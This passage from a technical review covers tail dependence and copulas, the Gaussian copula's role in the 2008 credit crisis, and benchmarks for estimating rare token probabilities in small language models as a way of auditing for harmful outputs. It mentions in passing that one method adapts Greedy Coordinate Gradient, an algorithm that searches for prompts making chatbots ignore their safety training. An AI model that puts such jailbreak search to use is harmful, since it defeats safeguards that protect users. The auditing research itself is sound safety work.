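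Two events can also be linked in several ways, some making them more likely to occur together and others less likely, as with pairs of primes that differ by two. If x is a prime greater than 2, x + 2 is odd, which Christiano and colleagues note makes it twice as likely to be prime. However, no prime p greater than 2 can divide both x and x + 2, which lowers the estimate. Compared with the fully corrected count, the plain independence estimate is 24 per cent too low, but correcting only for oddness makes it 51 per cent too high. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can sometimes make an estimate worse. An auditor who finds and corrects one dependence inside a network therefore isn't guaranteed a smaller error, and can't tell from the correction whether the new estimate is too high or too low.

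### Tail dependence

The tail-dependence coefficient describes how strongly extremes attract each other in the limit. Let x_q and y_q be the levels that X and Y each exceed with probability q. The coefficient of upper tail dependence is

λ = lim P(Y > y_q | X > x_q), as q → 0,

when this limit exists. If X and Y are independent, the conditional probability is q and λ is zero. If λ is 0.2, then whenever X passes its one-in-a-billion level, Y passes its own about one time in five.

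As Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) explain in *The Devil is in the Tails*, λ depends only on the copula, a function C that joins two separate distributions F and G into a joint one:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

The Gaussian copula is the dependence structure of a bivariate normal distribution, and we can combine it with marginal distributions of any shape. A model can therefore match the heavy tails of X and Y exactly and still join them with a Gaussian copula.

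For a Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever the correlation ρ is below 1. To see why, suppose that X and Y are jointly normal with variance 1 and that X has reached a high level t. Y then has mean ρt and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To reach t as well, Y must be

t × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

of these standard deviations above its new mean. This distance grows in proportion to t, so the chance that Y also reaches t falls to zero. With ρ = 0.5 and t = 6, it is about 3.5 standard deviations.

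A multivariate Student-t distribution has a positive coefficient even when its correlations are zero. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, start from its representation as a mixture of Gaussians, which amounts to multiplying a Gaussian vector by a random scale that all its components share. This is the shared-scale example with a continuous range of scales and no maximum. An extreme X usually means that the scale was large, and a large scale makes an extreme Y more likely at every level, however high. With ν degrees of freedom,

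λ = 2 × P( T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) ),

where T has a Student-t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 5, λ is 0.05 at zero correlation and 0.21 at a correlation of 0.5.

If each of two events has probability 10^-9, the probability that both occur is approximately:

| Dependence structure | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10^-18 | 4 × 10^-13 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 5 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |

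At zero correlation, the answers differ by a factor of 50 million, although the separate probabilities and the correlation are the same.

Multiplying probabilities can underestimate the chance of a joint rare event even when λ = 0, the case statisticians call asymptotic independence. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) shows that in the Gaussian case the joint probability falls as q^(2/(1+ρ)), apart from a slowly changing factor, compared with q² under independence. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and q = 10^-9, the independence estimate is too low by a factor of about 400,000, and the error grows as q falls. The shared-scale example also has λ = 0, because its scale cannot exceed 3, and the product there was 100 times too low.

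It is hard to distinguish between dependence structures using a sample of ordinary size. Donnelly and Embrechts simulate 5,000 points from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, which has tail dependence (λ = 0.59 here). Both simulations use normal variables with a correlation of about 0.7. Both coordinates exceed 2 in 43 Gaussian points and 70 Gumbel points, and exceed 3 in one Gaussian point and five Gumbel points. The counts above 3 are too small to mean much alone, but an exact calculation gives expected counts of 1.2 and 4.0. The probability that both coordinates exceed six standard deviations is about 60 times as high under the Gumbel copula as under the Gaussian, but neither sample is likely to contain such a point.

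The same scarcity of extreme data makes it hard to estimate λ directly. In *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005) survey methods that range from fitting a specific family of distributions to assuming no family at all, and use simulations to compare their strengths and weaknesses. Since λ is a limit, estimating it from a finite sample also requires assuming that the pattern in the observed tail continues beyond the data.

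### The Gaussian copula in credit markets

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks and rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to value claims on large pools of loans. A bank pooled mortgages or bonds and sold the right to their income as a collateralised debt obligation, divided into layers called tranches. Defaults reduced payments to the equity tranche first, then the mezzanine tranche, and finally the senior tranche. According to Donnelly and Embrechts, these tranches typically made up 5, 15 and 80 per cent of the pool's value. Holders of the senior tranche lost income only if more than 20 per cent of the pool defaulted, so the tranche's safety depended on the probability of many defaults occurring together.

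In 2000, David Li proposed using a copula to join the distributions of the individual default times, with the Gaussian copula as an example. The usual version of his model gives each borrower i an asset value

Z_i = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i,

where Z is a market factor common to all borrowers and ε_i is specific to one. All of these are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and a borrower defaults if Z_i falls below a threshold. Once Z is known, the model treats defaults as independent, so all the dependence between borrowers comes from one Gaussian factor and one number, ρ.

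The Gaussian copula model was simple and fast, and by the end of 2004 all three main rating agencies had included it in their methods. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how analysts chose where each tranche would begin and end, then used the model to calculate its risk of default. Issuers made the senior tranche as large as they could without losing its AAA rating. If the model underestimated joint defaults, they could sell more of the pool as nearly risk-free. *The Gaussian Copula and Modelling Practices in Investment Banking* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013), which draws on 114 interviews with market participants, describes this family of models as centrally involved in the financial crisis.

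Donnelly and Embrechts object that defaults under a Gaussian copula become independent in the extreme tail, whereas companies default in clusters during a crisis. This error leads to underestimating the risk of the senior tranche, but its direction differs for other tranches. In their example with 125 bonds, a higher correlation between defaults raises the expected loss on the senior tranche and lowers it on the equity tranche, because both very many and very few defaults become more likely. It can raise or lower the expected loss on the mezzanine tranche, depending on each bond's default probability.

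The model's inputs were also poor. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) points out that the correlation came from a short history in which house prices were rising, so joint defaults appeared very unlikely. The effect of this input can be large even if the formula is right. For a very large pool in which each loan has a 5 per cent chance of default, the one-factor model gives the following probabilities that more than 20 per cent of the loans default:

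- 1.1 × 10^-4 if ρ is 0.05
- 3.7 × 10^-3 if ρ is 0.1
- 2.3 × 10^-2 if ρ is 0.2

Increasing ρ from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the event 200 times as likely, with no change to the Gaussian assumption.

Donnelly and Embrechts argue that a misuse of mathematics was at worst a partial cause of the crisis, and they reject the popular story that one formula caused it. They also blame lenders who kept none of the riskiest part of the loans they sold, rating agencies that advised issuers on the products they rated, and a failure to test what would happen if American house prices fell. According to *Model risk on credit risk* (2015), none of the main commercial models of credit portfolios adequately captured the tail risk either.

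The formula's limitations were known before the crisis. Embrechts had warned about relying on correlation in a March 1999 talk, and Li told him in the coffee break that he was applying copulas to credit. In May 2005, an unexpected downgrade of Ford and General Motors caused large losses for investors who had used the model to hedge one tranche with another, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the model's limitations on its front page. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) adds that its authors had published their own criticisms in 2006.

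So many causes acted at once that the crisis can't be used to measure how much error came from the Gaussian copula itself. Donnelly and Embrechts believe that many companies would have avoided the AAA tranches if they had recalculated the prices with a Gumbel or Student-t copula. This is plausible but untestable. They would keep models based on the normal distribution but use them alongside several others, including some that allow for joint extremes.

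## How the approximations ranked on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested both approximations on language models small enough that they could measure the true probabilities by brute force. Fitting a Gaussian worked barely better than giving every target token the same estimate. Assuming independence worked better than fitting a Gaussian but worse than two versions of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the target token.

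### The benchmark

The three models are transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and produces an activation of 512 numbers just before the output step. Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions for them, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens:

- hex: hexadecimal characters
- camel: capitalised word fragments from Python code
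- colon: Python tokens ending with a colon
- if: Python tokens starting with "if"
- caps: "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation
- english: English words and punctuation
- spanish: fragments of Spanish text
- icl: a repeating pattern that begins, for example, "A for American R for Return"

Every distribution draws each token independently, apart from the fixed parts of these patterns, so even the English inputs are jumbles of words. One begins "ating. is invent School not found from".

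For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often each token had the highest logit. They then randomly picked 256 tokens with measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The hex distribution had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so they used all of them. The benchmark contains nearly 6,000 probabilities in total.

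Each method had to estimate these probabilities from about 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. A token with probability 10^-7 would appear in only about one in 150 samples of that size, so counting occurrences would almost always give an estimate of zero.

The measured probabilities are estimates from 2^32 samples. A token with probability 10^-9 appears only about four times in that many samples, which gives a standard error of about 48 per cent, according to Parulekar and Liu. At 10^-5 the standard error is about half a per cent. This noise matters for any single very rare token, but it is small compared with the errors of the methods.

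To avoid overfitting, Wu and Hilton developed the methods on the first four distributions and finalised them before testing them on the other four. The results were similar on both sets.

### Gaussian Logit Difference

Gaussian Logit Difference is the calculation from the "tree" example, applied to 65,536 random inputs. It takes the target token's logit minus the highest logit on each input, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these differences, and estimates the probability that the difference reaches zero. Wu and Hilton replace the exact Gaussian tail probability with a more flexible formula,

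exp( −(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b ) + c.

Wu and Hilton choose the constants a, b, c and ε that score best across all the target tokens of a distribution, using the tokens' true probabilities. If a is 0.707, b is −2.7 and the other two are zero, a threshold six standard deviations from the mean gets a probability of about 10^-9, as it would under a Gaussian. If a is 0.5 instead, the same threshold gets 8 × 10^-6. The choice of constants can therefore change an estimate by several orders of magnitude, and the paper does not list the values obtained. The test measures how well the distance to the threshold, in standard deviations, predicts a token's probability after this adjustment, not how accurate an unadjusted Gaussian would be.

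With this many samples, sampling error in μ and σ plays little part.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition replaces the Gaussian assumption with an assumption of independence:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the last activation for each.
2. Whiten the activations.
3. Identify the accepting region, which contains all the whitened activations that make the model output the target token.
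4. Find the point in this region closest to the mean. The direction from the mean to that point is the shortest accepting direction.
5. Split each activation into its component along this direction, a, and the remainder, b. The first piece is a single number, while the second has 511 dimensions.
6. Pair every a with every b, as if the two were independent, and report the share of the n² combinations that fall in the accepting region.

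The accepting region is convex because the target token must score higher than 48,261 other tokens, and each of these excludes the activations on one side of a flat boundary. To find the region's closest point to the mean, the algorithm starts at the mean and repeatedly picks a token that still scores higher than the target, then moves the shortest distance that makes the two scores equal. Each time it reaches the accepting region, it shrinks the vector by one per cent and continues.

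Convexity also makes the last step fast, because for each b, the values of a that lead to the target token form a single interval. The algorithm sorts the a values once and looks up how many fall in each interval, instead of checking all 4.3 billion combinations.

Both pieces come from real activations, so the method makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution. A Gaussian assumption only motivates the choice of direction, since the closest accepting point would be the most likely one if the whitened activations were Gaussian.

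*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), an undergraduate thesis that includes these experiments, describes a version that models one of the two pieces as Gaussian. This version can give a positive estimate even when no combination comes close to the accepting region, but it performed worse than the original. Wu also tried carrying means and covariances through the network layer by layer, as the Alignment Research Center proposed. That did poorly too, which Wu attributes to activations being "highly non-Gaussian", especially for input distributions with few possible values.

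### When recombination gives a quadratic gain

Recombining the pieces helps only if both contribute to the rare event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a simplified case in which a and b are independent standard normal numbers and the model outputs the target token when

αa + βb > t, with α² + β² = 1.

The true probability p is then roughly e^(−t²/2). The largest of n normal samples is about √(2 ln n), so the most extreme combination of an a and a b reaches about (α + β)√(2 ln n). This passes the threshold t when n is around

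p^(−1/(α + β)²),

which is the number of samples the method needs to give a positive estimate consistently.

| Contribution of the two pieces | Samples needed | Samples for p = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one matters | p^(−1) | 1,000,000,000 |
| One has twice the weight of the other | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 |
| Equal weights | p^(−1/2) | 32,000 |

With equal weights, the method needs only the square root of the number of samples that counting needs. The method is named for this quadratic gain, and Wu and Hilton set their budget so that a method achieving it could cover the whole range of target probabilities. If only one piece matters, the method has no advantage over counting.

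An even split between a and b is hard to achieve in a real model because a has one dimension and b has 511. Wu and Hilton estimate informally that the chosen direction would have to be about 256 times as important as an average one. They tried several candidates before choosing the shortest accepting direction.

The method therefore needs an even split and independent pieces. An uneven split makes the estimate noisy, which more samples can fix, but dependence between the pieces causes a bias that more samples don't remove.

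### Two methods that search for inputs

For comparison, Wu and Hilton built two importance-sampling methods. One of them, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, still draws each input token independently, but with altered probabilities. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's logit. It then multiplies the token's original probability by e^(s/T) and rescales, where s is the estimated effect and T controls how strongly the method favours tokens with higher s. It refines its estimates of s over 256 batches of 256 inputs.

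This approach can miss inputs that produce the target token only because of how their tokens combine. For example, a model might produce the target token only when the last two input tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling accounts for such combinations by taking a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, again guided by a gradient, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its original probability times e^(M/T), where M is the target token's logit on that input. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training.

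If either method finds no input that produces the target token, its estimate is zero.

The budget favours the two importance-sampling methods. They need new samples for every target token, whereas the Gaussian and independence methods can use one set of 65,536 samples for all 256 tokens. Across all the tokens, the importance-sampling methods therefore use at least 256 times as many runs, and they also need gradient calculations.

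### Scoring

Wu and Hilton score each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q. A perfect estimate scores zero, and one that is either 5 times too low or 29 times too high scores 2.4. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting their honest expectation.

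If an estimate is zero, the loss is infinite, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore convert each estimate x into

ax^c + b

before scoring it. They choose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to make the loss as small as possible. Gaussian Logit Difference has its own formula with four constants, so it doesn't need this step.

Each token is scored using constants fit to all the other tokens in its group, so its own true probability can't improve its score. But the fit uses the true probabilities of up to 255 other rare tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that an auditor would not have these in practice, since rare probabilities are what the auditor is trying to estimate.

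The fit also hides the size and direction of the original errors. A method that always returned a thousandth of the true probability would get a perfect score with a = 1,000. A method that always returned the square of the true probability, such as 10^-18 instead of 10^-9, would get a perfect score with c = 1/2. The constants that minimise this loss make the average of p/q equal to 1 across the tokens used in the fit, which removes any overall tendency to estimate too high or too low.

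The scores therefore can't show whether either approximation's unfitted estimates are too high or too low on these models, or by how many orders of magnitude. Wu's thesis contains the same fitted scores and no table of unfitted errors. Wu and Hilton show unfitted estimates only in example scatter plots, which leave out the Gaussian method. Parulekar and Liu later scored unfitted estimates on the same benchmark and found that the independence method tends to overestimate.

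### Results

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions, with a typical error factor in brackets. The factors come from a second set of scores, in which Wu and Hilton refitted the curves to minimise the squared error in the logarithm of the probability. Taking the square root of the average squared error and converting it back from a logarithm gives the factor. (The logarithms must be natural, because base-10 logarithms could not produce errors as large as those reported.)

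| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 (13) | 2.59 (14) | 2.62 (14) |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 (11) | 2.50 (12) | 2.48 (12) |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 (7) | 2.09 (9) | 2.16 (9) |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 1.37 (4) | 1.70 (6) | 1.92 (7) |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 1.55 (6) | 1.65 (6) | 1.48 (5) |

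The first row represents ordinary counting, which gives zero for almost every token. The fit then turns all the zeros into the same number. The best such number is the average of the true probabilities, and its loss depends only on how widely those probabilities are spread. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^-9 to 10^-5, the loss would be about 2.4.

The Gaussian method reduces this loss by only 3 to 5 per cent, and in two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution it does slightly worse than the constant. If the logit differences were Gaussian, the fitted formula could match their tail probabilities to within about 20 per cent, and the loss would be well below 0.1. The differences must therefore be far from Gaussian in the tail. They must also deviate from a Gaussian in different ways for different tokens, since otherwise one fitted curve per distribution could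 have corrected the error. The distance to the threshold accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in log-probability between tokens.

The independence method accounts for 41 per cent of that variation on the one-layer model and 28 to 29 per cent on the others. It beats the Gaussian method in 20 of the 24 combinations. This result and the poor performance of Wu's partly Gaussian version suggest that the Gaussian assumption reduces accuracy on these models more than the independence assumption does.

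Results vary widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the four-layer model, the independence method reduces the loss by 42 per cent for English words, but by less than 5 per cent for hex, camel and icl. It beats both importance-sampling methods only on Spanish text with the one-layer model.

Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that treats tokens independently does better on the one-layer model, and the random walk does better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens and are harder to approximate with a linear function. The gap is largest on the four-layer model with the icl distribution, where the random walk scores 0.55 and the independence method scores 2.39.

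In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center describes both importance sampling methods as relatively simple and says that more advanced ones, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better.

### The effect of more samples

To test whether the independence method's errors came from too few samples or from the independence assumption, Wu and Hilton ran it with many more than 65,536 samples. Its score improved at first, then levelled off while still worse than those of the importance-sampling methods. They conclude that a poor independence assumption limits the method.

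As the number of samples grows, the method's estimate approaches the probability that a and b would land in the accepting region if they were independent. With unlimited samples, the noise from an uneven split disappears, so any remaining difference between the estimate and the true probability comes from dependence between a and b.

The levelling-off probably understates the effect of dependence, because Wu and Hilton calculated their scores after fitting, which left only errors that differ between tokens. If dependence had made every estimate a hundred times too high, the fit would have removed the error.

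Wu and Hilton describe this result in a single sentence and give neither the sample sizes nor the final loss. It would help to know how many samples they used, because the noise can take an enormous number of samples to disappear when one piece matters much more than the other.

The code also contained an error. Parulekar and Liu found that the search for the shortest accepting direction treated some constraints as violated when the current point satisfied them but lay close to the boundary. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in this step and did not expect them to affect the results, but Parulekar and Liu report that their correction improved the method's performance. The published scores for the independence method are therefore somewhat too pessimistic, and the level at which it stops improving may also be too pessimistic. The mathematical argument still holds because it applies to any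 choice of direction.

### Limits of the benchmark

Every event in the benchmark is the choice of a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a developer worried about one token could filter it out. Harmful behaviour is more likely to involve a long response or a series of actions, such as forming a plan and carrying it out. The probability of such behaviour depends on many successive outputs, and the benchmark doesn't test whether either approximation can estimate it.

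The input tokens are also independent of one another, unlike words in real text. Wu and Hilton chose independent tokens because one of their importance-sampling methods requires them and the other is much easier to run with them. The Alignment Research Center notes that the Gaussian and independence methods would work unchanged on other input distributions. However, in natural text, a shared topic or style could affect many parts of an activation at once, which might make the independence assumption less accurate than it was here.

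The choice of target tokens favours methods that search for inputs. Each target token had a measured probability of at least 10^-9, which means it appeared at least five times in the 2^32 samples, so random sampling could find inputs that produce it. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation mainly for cases where finding such an input is infeasible, as with the hash function. Their ranking is not evidence about those cases.

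## Which way the estimates err on the same models

Wu and Hilton fitted the estimates to the known probabilities before scoring them, so their scores rank the methods but don't show whether a method tends to estimate too high or too low. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published a rerun of the benchmark that scored the raw estimates. They found that the independence method overestimates on average, most strongly for the rarest tokens. Their new estimator requires an assumption about the shape of the activation distribution. When they assumed a Gaussian, it underestimated the probabilities of 11 of 12 difficult tokens by a factor of a thousand or more.

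They did not rerun Gaussian Logit Difference, so their evidence about the Gaussian approximation comes entirely from the new estimator.

### The uncorrected estimates

The rerun used the same three models, eight input distributions and range of target probabilities, but with the corrected code for the independence method.

Parulekar and Liu plotted each estimate against the measured probability. Most of the independence method's estimates were too high, and the gap widened as that probability fell towards 10^-9. The two importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them. These methods had ranked first after fitting but ranked last on every model without it.

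Some of the widening gap would appear with any estimator that distinguishes poorly between tokens. A method that always returned 10^-7 would be a hundred times too high for a token whose true probability is 10^-9 and a hundred times too low for one at 10^-5. This effect can't explain why the estimates are too high on average.

### Splitting one rare event into commoner ones

The new estimator is called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting. Splitting is an old technique from physics for simulating rare events. It relies on the fact that a very small probability can be a product of many moderate ones. If s is the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit, then for any rising sequence of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_k below zero,

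P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_k).

This is an exact identity, and it involves no assumption of independence. The method estimates each factor in turn:

1. Take 2,000 activations recorded from random inputs and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level at the 60th percentile of these values, so that about 40 per cent of the activations reach it.
3. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
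4. Move each copy through activation space in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

If each level has a probability of 0.4 given the previous one, reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels. Two thousand activations are plenty for estimating a probability of 0.4.

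Step 4 is difficult because, after a few levels, the copies have moved beyond any activation in the sample, so the sample can't show how common different activations are there. Parulekar and Liu instead use a prior, an explicit formula for the distribution of activations. Each random step includes a small push towards activations that are more probable under the prior. An acceptance rule then ensures that, after enough steps, the copies follow the prior restricted to the region above the current level.

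With ideal sampling, the method gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the prior assigns to the accepting region. This probability equals the network's true probability only if the prior's tail is correct.

The method is also slow. On the two-layer model it takes about 400 seconds per token, while the independence method takes 1.3 seconds once the activations have been recorded.

### The assumptions in the prior

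Under the default prior, the 512 coordinates of a whitened activation are independent, and each has a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Increasing the degrees of freedom thins the tails and brings the prior closer to a Gaussian, so the estimate can involve both the independence and Gaussian approximations.

Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method has the same independence problem as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but they argue that their version of the assumption is explicit, so a researcher can replace the prior with a better one.

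The two independence assumptions differ, however, in what they can get wrong. Quadratic Logit Decomposition recombines two pieces of real activations, so only their combination can be wrong. The prior assumes that 512 coordinates are independent, which also affects the tail in most directions. A logit depends on many coordinates, and a sum of many independent Student-t variables is nearly Gaussian except far from its centre. The prior can therefore have heavy tails along each coordinate but much thinner tails in the direction that leads to the target token.

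Many linear transformations whiten the same data, and they differ by a rotation. Unlike a Gaussian prior, a product of Student-t distributions can change when rotated, so the estimate can depend on which transformation is used, even though that choice has nothing to do with the network.

### Thicker and thinner tails

Parulekar and Liu tested how much the prior's tail matters by varying its degrees of freedom on the two-layer model. They ran the estimator once per target token, with 12 tokens from each of three input distributions (hex, colon and english), and counted the estimates that were at least three orders of magnitude too low.

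On the hex distribution, the result depended heavily on the prior:

| Degrees of freedom | Share of hex tokens too low by 1,000 times or more | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0 of 12 |
| 5 (the default) | 8% | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 50% | 6 of 12 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 92% | 11 of 12 |

The colon and english distributions barely changed.

This is the clearest evidence from these models of which way the Gaussian estimate errs. On hex inputs, a Gaussian assigns far too little probability to the activations that produce rare tokens, so the estimate understates the risk. The samples are small, but a difference between 0 and 11 out of 12 tokens is unlikely to be chance. The result may be specific to inputs like these, since Parulekar and Liu chose hard cases and two of the three distributions showed little effect. Hex inputs use a small set of tokens, and Wu had found that activations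 were especially far from Gaussian on such inputs.

The test counts only severe underestimates. A prior with tails that were much too heavy would also score 0 per cent, so the top row doesn't show that 3 degrees of freedom gives accurate estimates. Parulekar and Liu describe their default of 5 degrees of freedom as a tuned compromise. They chose a Student-t prior after testing on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, where the median loss was about five times as high with Gaussian priors as with Student-t priors.

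The experiment may also have changed the priors' overall width along with the thickness of their tails. The published algorithm gives each coordinate a Student-t distribution with a scale of 1. With ν degrees of freedom, this distribution has variance ν/(ν − 2), whereas the whitened activations have variance 1. If the ablation kept the same scale, the priors with heavier tails were also wider overall, with standard deviations of 1.73 for 3 degrees of freedom, 1.29 for 5 and 1.12 for 10.

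The width of the prior alone can have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose the accepting region begins six standard deviations from the mean of the real activations, in a direction to which many coordinates contribute. If we treat the prior as Gaussian in that direction, the probability of reaching the region is 10^-9 when the prior's standard deviation matches that of the real activations, 4 × 10^-8 when it is 1.12 times as large, 1.7 × 10^-6 at 1.29 times and 2.7 × 10^-4 at 1.73 times. A Gaussian prior with an inflated variance might therefore have prevented some of the same underestimates. The results show that a Gaussian with the matching variance gives estimates that are too low, but they don't separate the effect of the prior's tail shape from the effect of its width.

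### A shared tail

In a second test, Parulekar and Liu replaced the independent coordinates with a multivariate Student-t distribution, again with 5 degrees of freedom. Its coordinates have a common random scale, so they tend to take extreme values together (tail dependence). The share of severely underestimated tokens fell from 8 per cent to 0 for hex and stayed at 0 for colon and english.

The direction is what we would expect from tail dependence. This comparison is also cleaner than the first, because two priors with the same scale and degrees of freedom have the same variance. But 8 per cent of 12 tokens is one token, and one token changing sides between two single runs is weak evidence that dependence matters on these models.

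### The sampler or the prior

Another possible cause of the severe underestimates is that 900 steps were too few for the copies to spread out. In that case, the method could give a wrong answer even with a perfect prior.

Parulekar and Liu looked for signs of this problem in two ways. They first checked how often the sampler accepted its proposed steps. The rates clustered near the theoretical ideal for this kind of sampler, about 57 per cent, including in runs that ended in severe underestimates. They also measured how long values of s stayed correlated as a copy moved. In representative runs, the correlation lasted about 9 to 13 steps, far fewer than the 900 available at each level.

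These checks can only rule out obvious failures. Copies could move freely in s but stay in one part of the accepting region, and neither measurement would detect this. The ablation is stronger evidence because it changed the prior but kept the same sampling method, and nearly all the severe underestimates disappeared.

Repeated runs also suggest that the error is systematic. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation-based methods five times on each of 264 tokens. Repeated estimates from the splitting method typically differed by at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, and those from the independence method differed by even less. The errors varied much more between tokens, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for splitting and 0.6 to 1.8 for independence. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2 per cent of the total variance in any setting. Agreement between repeated runs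 of either method is therefore almost no evidence that its estimates are accurate.

### A loss with adjustable asymmetry

To score estimates of zero without fitting them first, Parulekar and Liu replace the Itakura–Saito loss with a family of losses that stay finite. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, the loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = q.

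The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at q = 0. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is above 1.5, the loss is larger for an underestimate by a given factor than for an overestimate by the same factor, and it is smaller when α is below 1.5.

Two values of α are enough to show the effect. If we ignore ε, then at α = 1.5 an error by a factor of m in either direction costs

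2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

At α = 2, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which is about ln m − 1 for an m-fold overestimate and nearly m for an m-fold underestimate.

The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two estimators. Suppose estimator A's estimates are ten times too high on half of the tokens and ten times too low on the other half, while estimator B's estimates are always a hundred times too high. At α = 1.5, A scores 3.0 and B scores 16.2, so A is much better. At α = 2, A scores 4.0 and B scores 3.6, so B is slightly better.

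The same reversal occurs on the benchmark. The table shows the loss averaged over the eight input distributions, and lower is better.

| Loss | Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | Splitting | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| α = 1.5 | Independence | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| α = 2 | Splitting | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| α = 2 | Independence | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalised almost equally, the splitting method does clearly better on two models and slightly better on the third. When underestimates are penalised heavily, the independence method does better on all three. Parulekar and Liu explain that its upward bias protects it against severe underestimates. The splitting method's estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more between tokens, and its occasional severe underestimates dominate its average penalty.

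The hex distribution strongly affects these averages. On the two-layer model at α = 1.5, the two methods nearly tie because splitting scores 273 on hex. Across the other seven distributions, splitting averages 19 and the independence method 52. At α = 2, hex accounts for more than nine-tenths of the splitting method's average on the same model.

### The direction implied by the scores

Parulekar and Liu show the direction of the errors only in scatter plots, but we can recover some of it from the scores. On the one-layer model with the colon distribution, the independence method scores 58.2 at α = 1.5 and 5.3 at α = 2. If every token had the same error, the first score would mean that the estimates were off by a factor of about 960. At α = 2, an overestimate of that size would score about 5.9 and an underestimate about 950. The actual score is 5.3, so nearly all the large errors must be overestimates.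 Because the score for an overestimate at α = 2 depends on the logarithm of the error factor, the 5.3 also suggests that a typical estimate is a few hundred times too high.

On hex inputs to the two-layer model at α = 2, the independence method must have underestimated at least one token's probability by a factor of more than 14,000. Its average loss is 14,600, which overestimates alone can't produce. No estimate can exceed 1, so even for a token with a true probability of 10^-9, the largest possible overestimate gives a loss of only about 20.

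This is an inference from the published average, which isn't enough to determine how many tokens were affected. The group has 159 tokens, so their losses add up to about 2.3 million. A single estimate of zero for a token with a probability of 8 × 10^-7 would account for the whole total.

The independence method's average exceeds 20 in 7 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, which means that it underestimated the probability of at least one token in each of those 7. The splitting method's average exceeds 20 in 20 of the 24. Although the independence method's estimates are usually much too high, a developer could not treat either method's estimates as upper bounds.

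Parulekar and Liu use a constant ε = 3.5 × 10^-12, which keeps the loss close to symmetric for errors of up to about a factor of ten. For larger errors on the rarest tokens, the loss penalizes underestimates less than overestimates. If the true probability is 10^-9, a thousandfold overestimate gives a loss of about 59, a thousandfold underestimate about 26, and an estimate of zero about 30.

Because of this leniency, an estimate of zero has a loss of at most about 67 for the rarest group of tokens, which appeared between 5 and 19 times in the 4.3 billion reference samples. The independence method's average loss on these tokens is 139 on the one-layer model, 108 on the two-layer model and 95 on the four-layer model, so always estimating zero would have scored better. These averages also confirm that the method errs by overestimating, because no underestimate in this group could produce a loss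 that large. If every estimate were about 5,000 times too high, the average loss would be 139, as it is on the one-layer model.

The splitting method also beats the independence method on all three models under squared error in the log probability, which treats overestimates and underestimates equally, so its advantage does not depend only on this feature of the loss.

### Why independence errs upward

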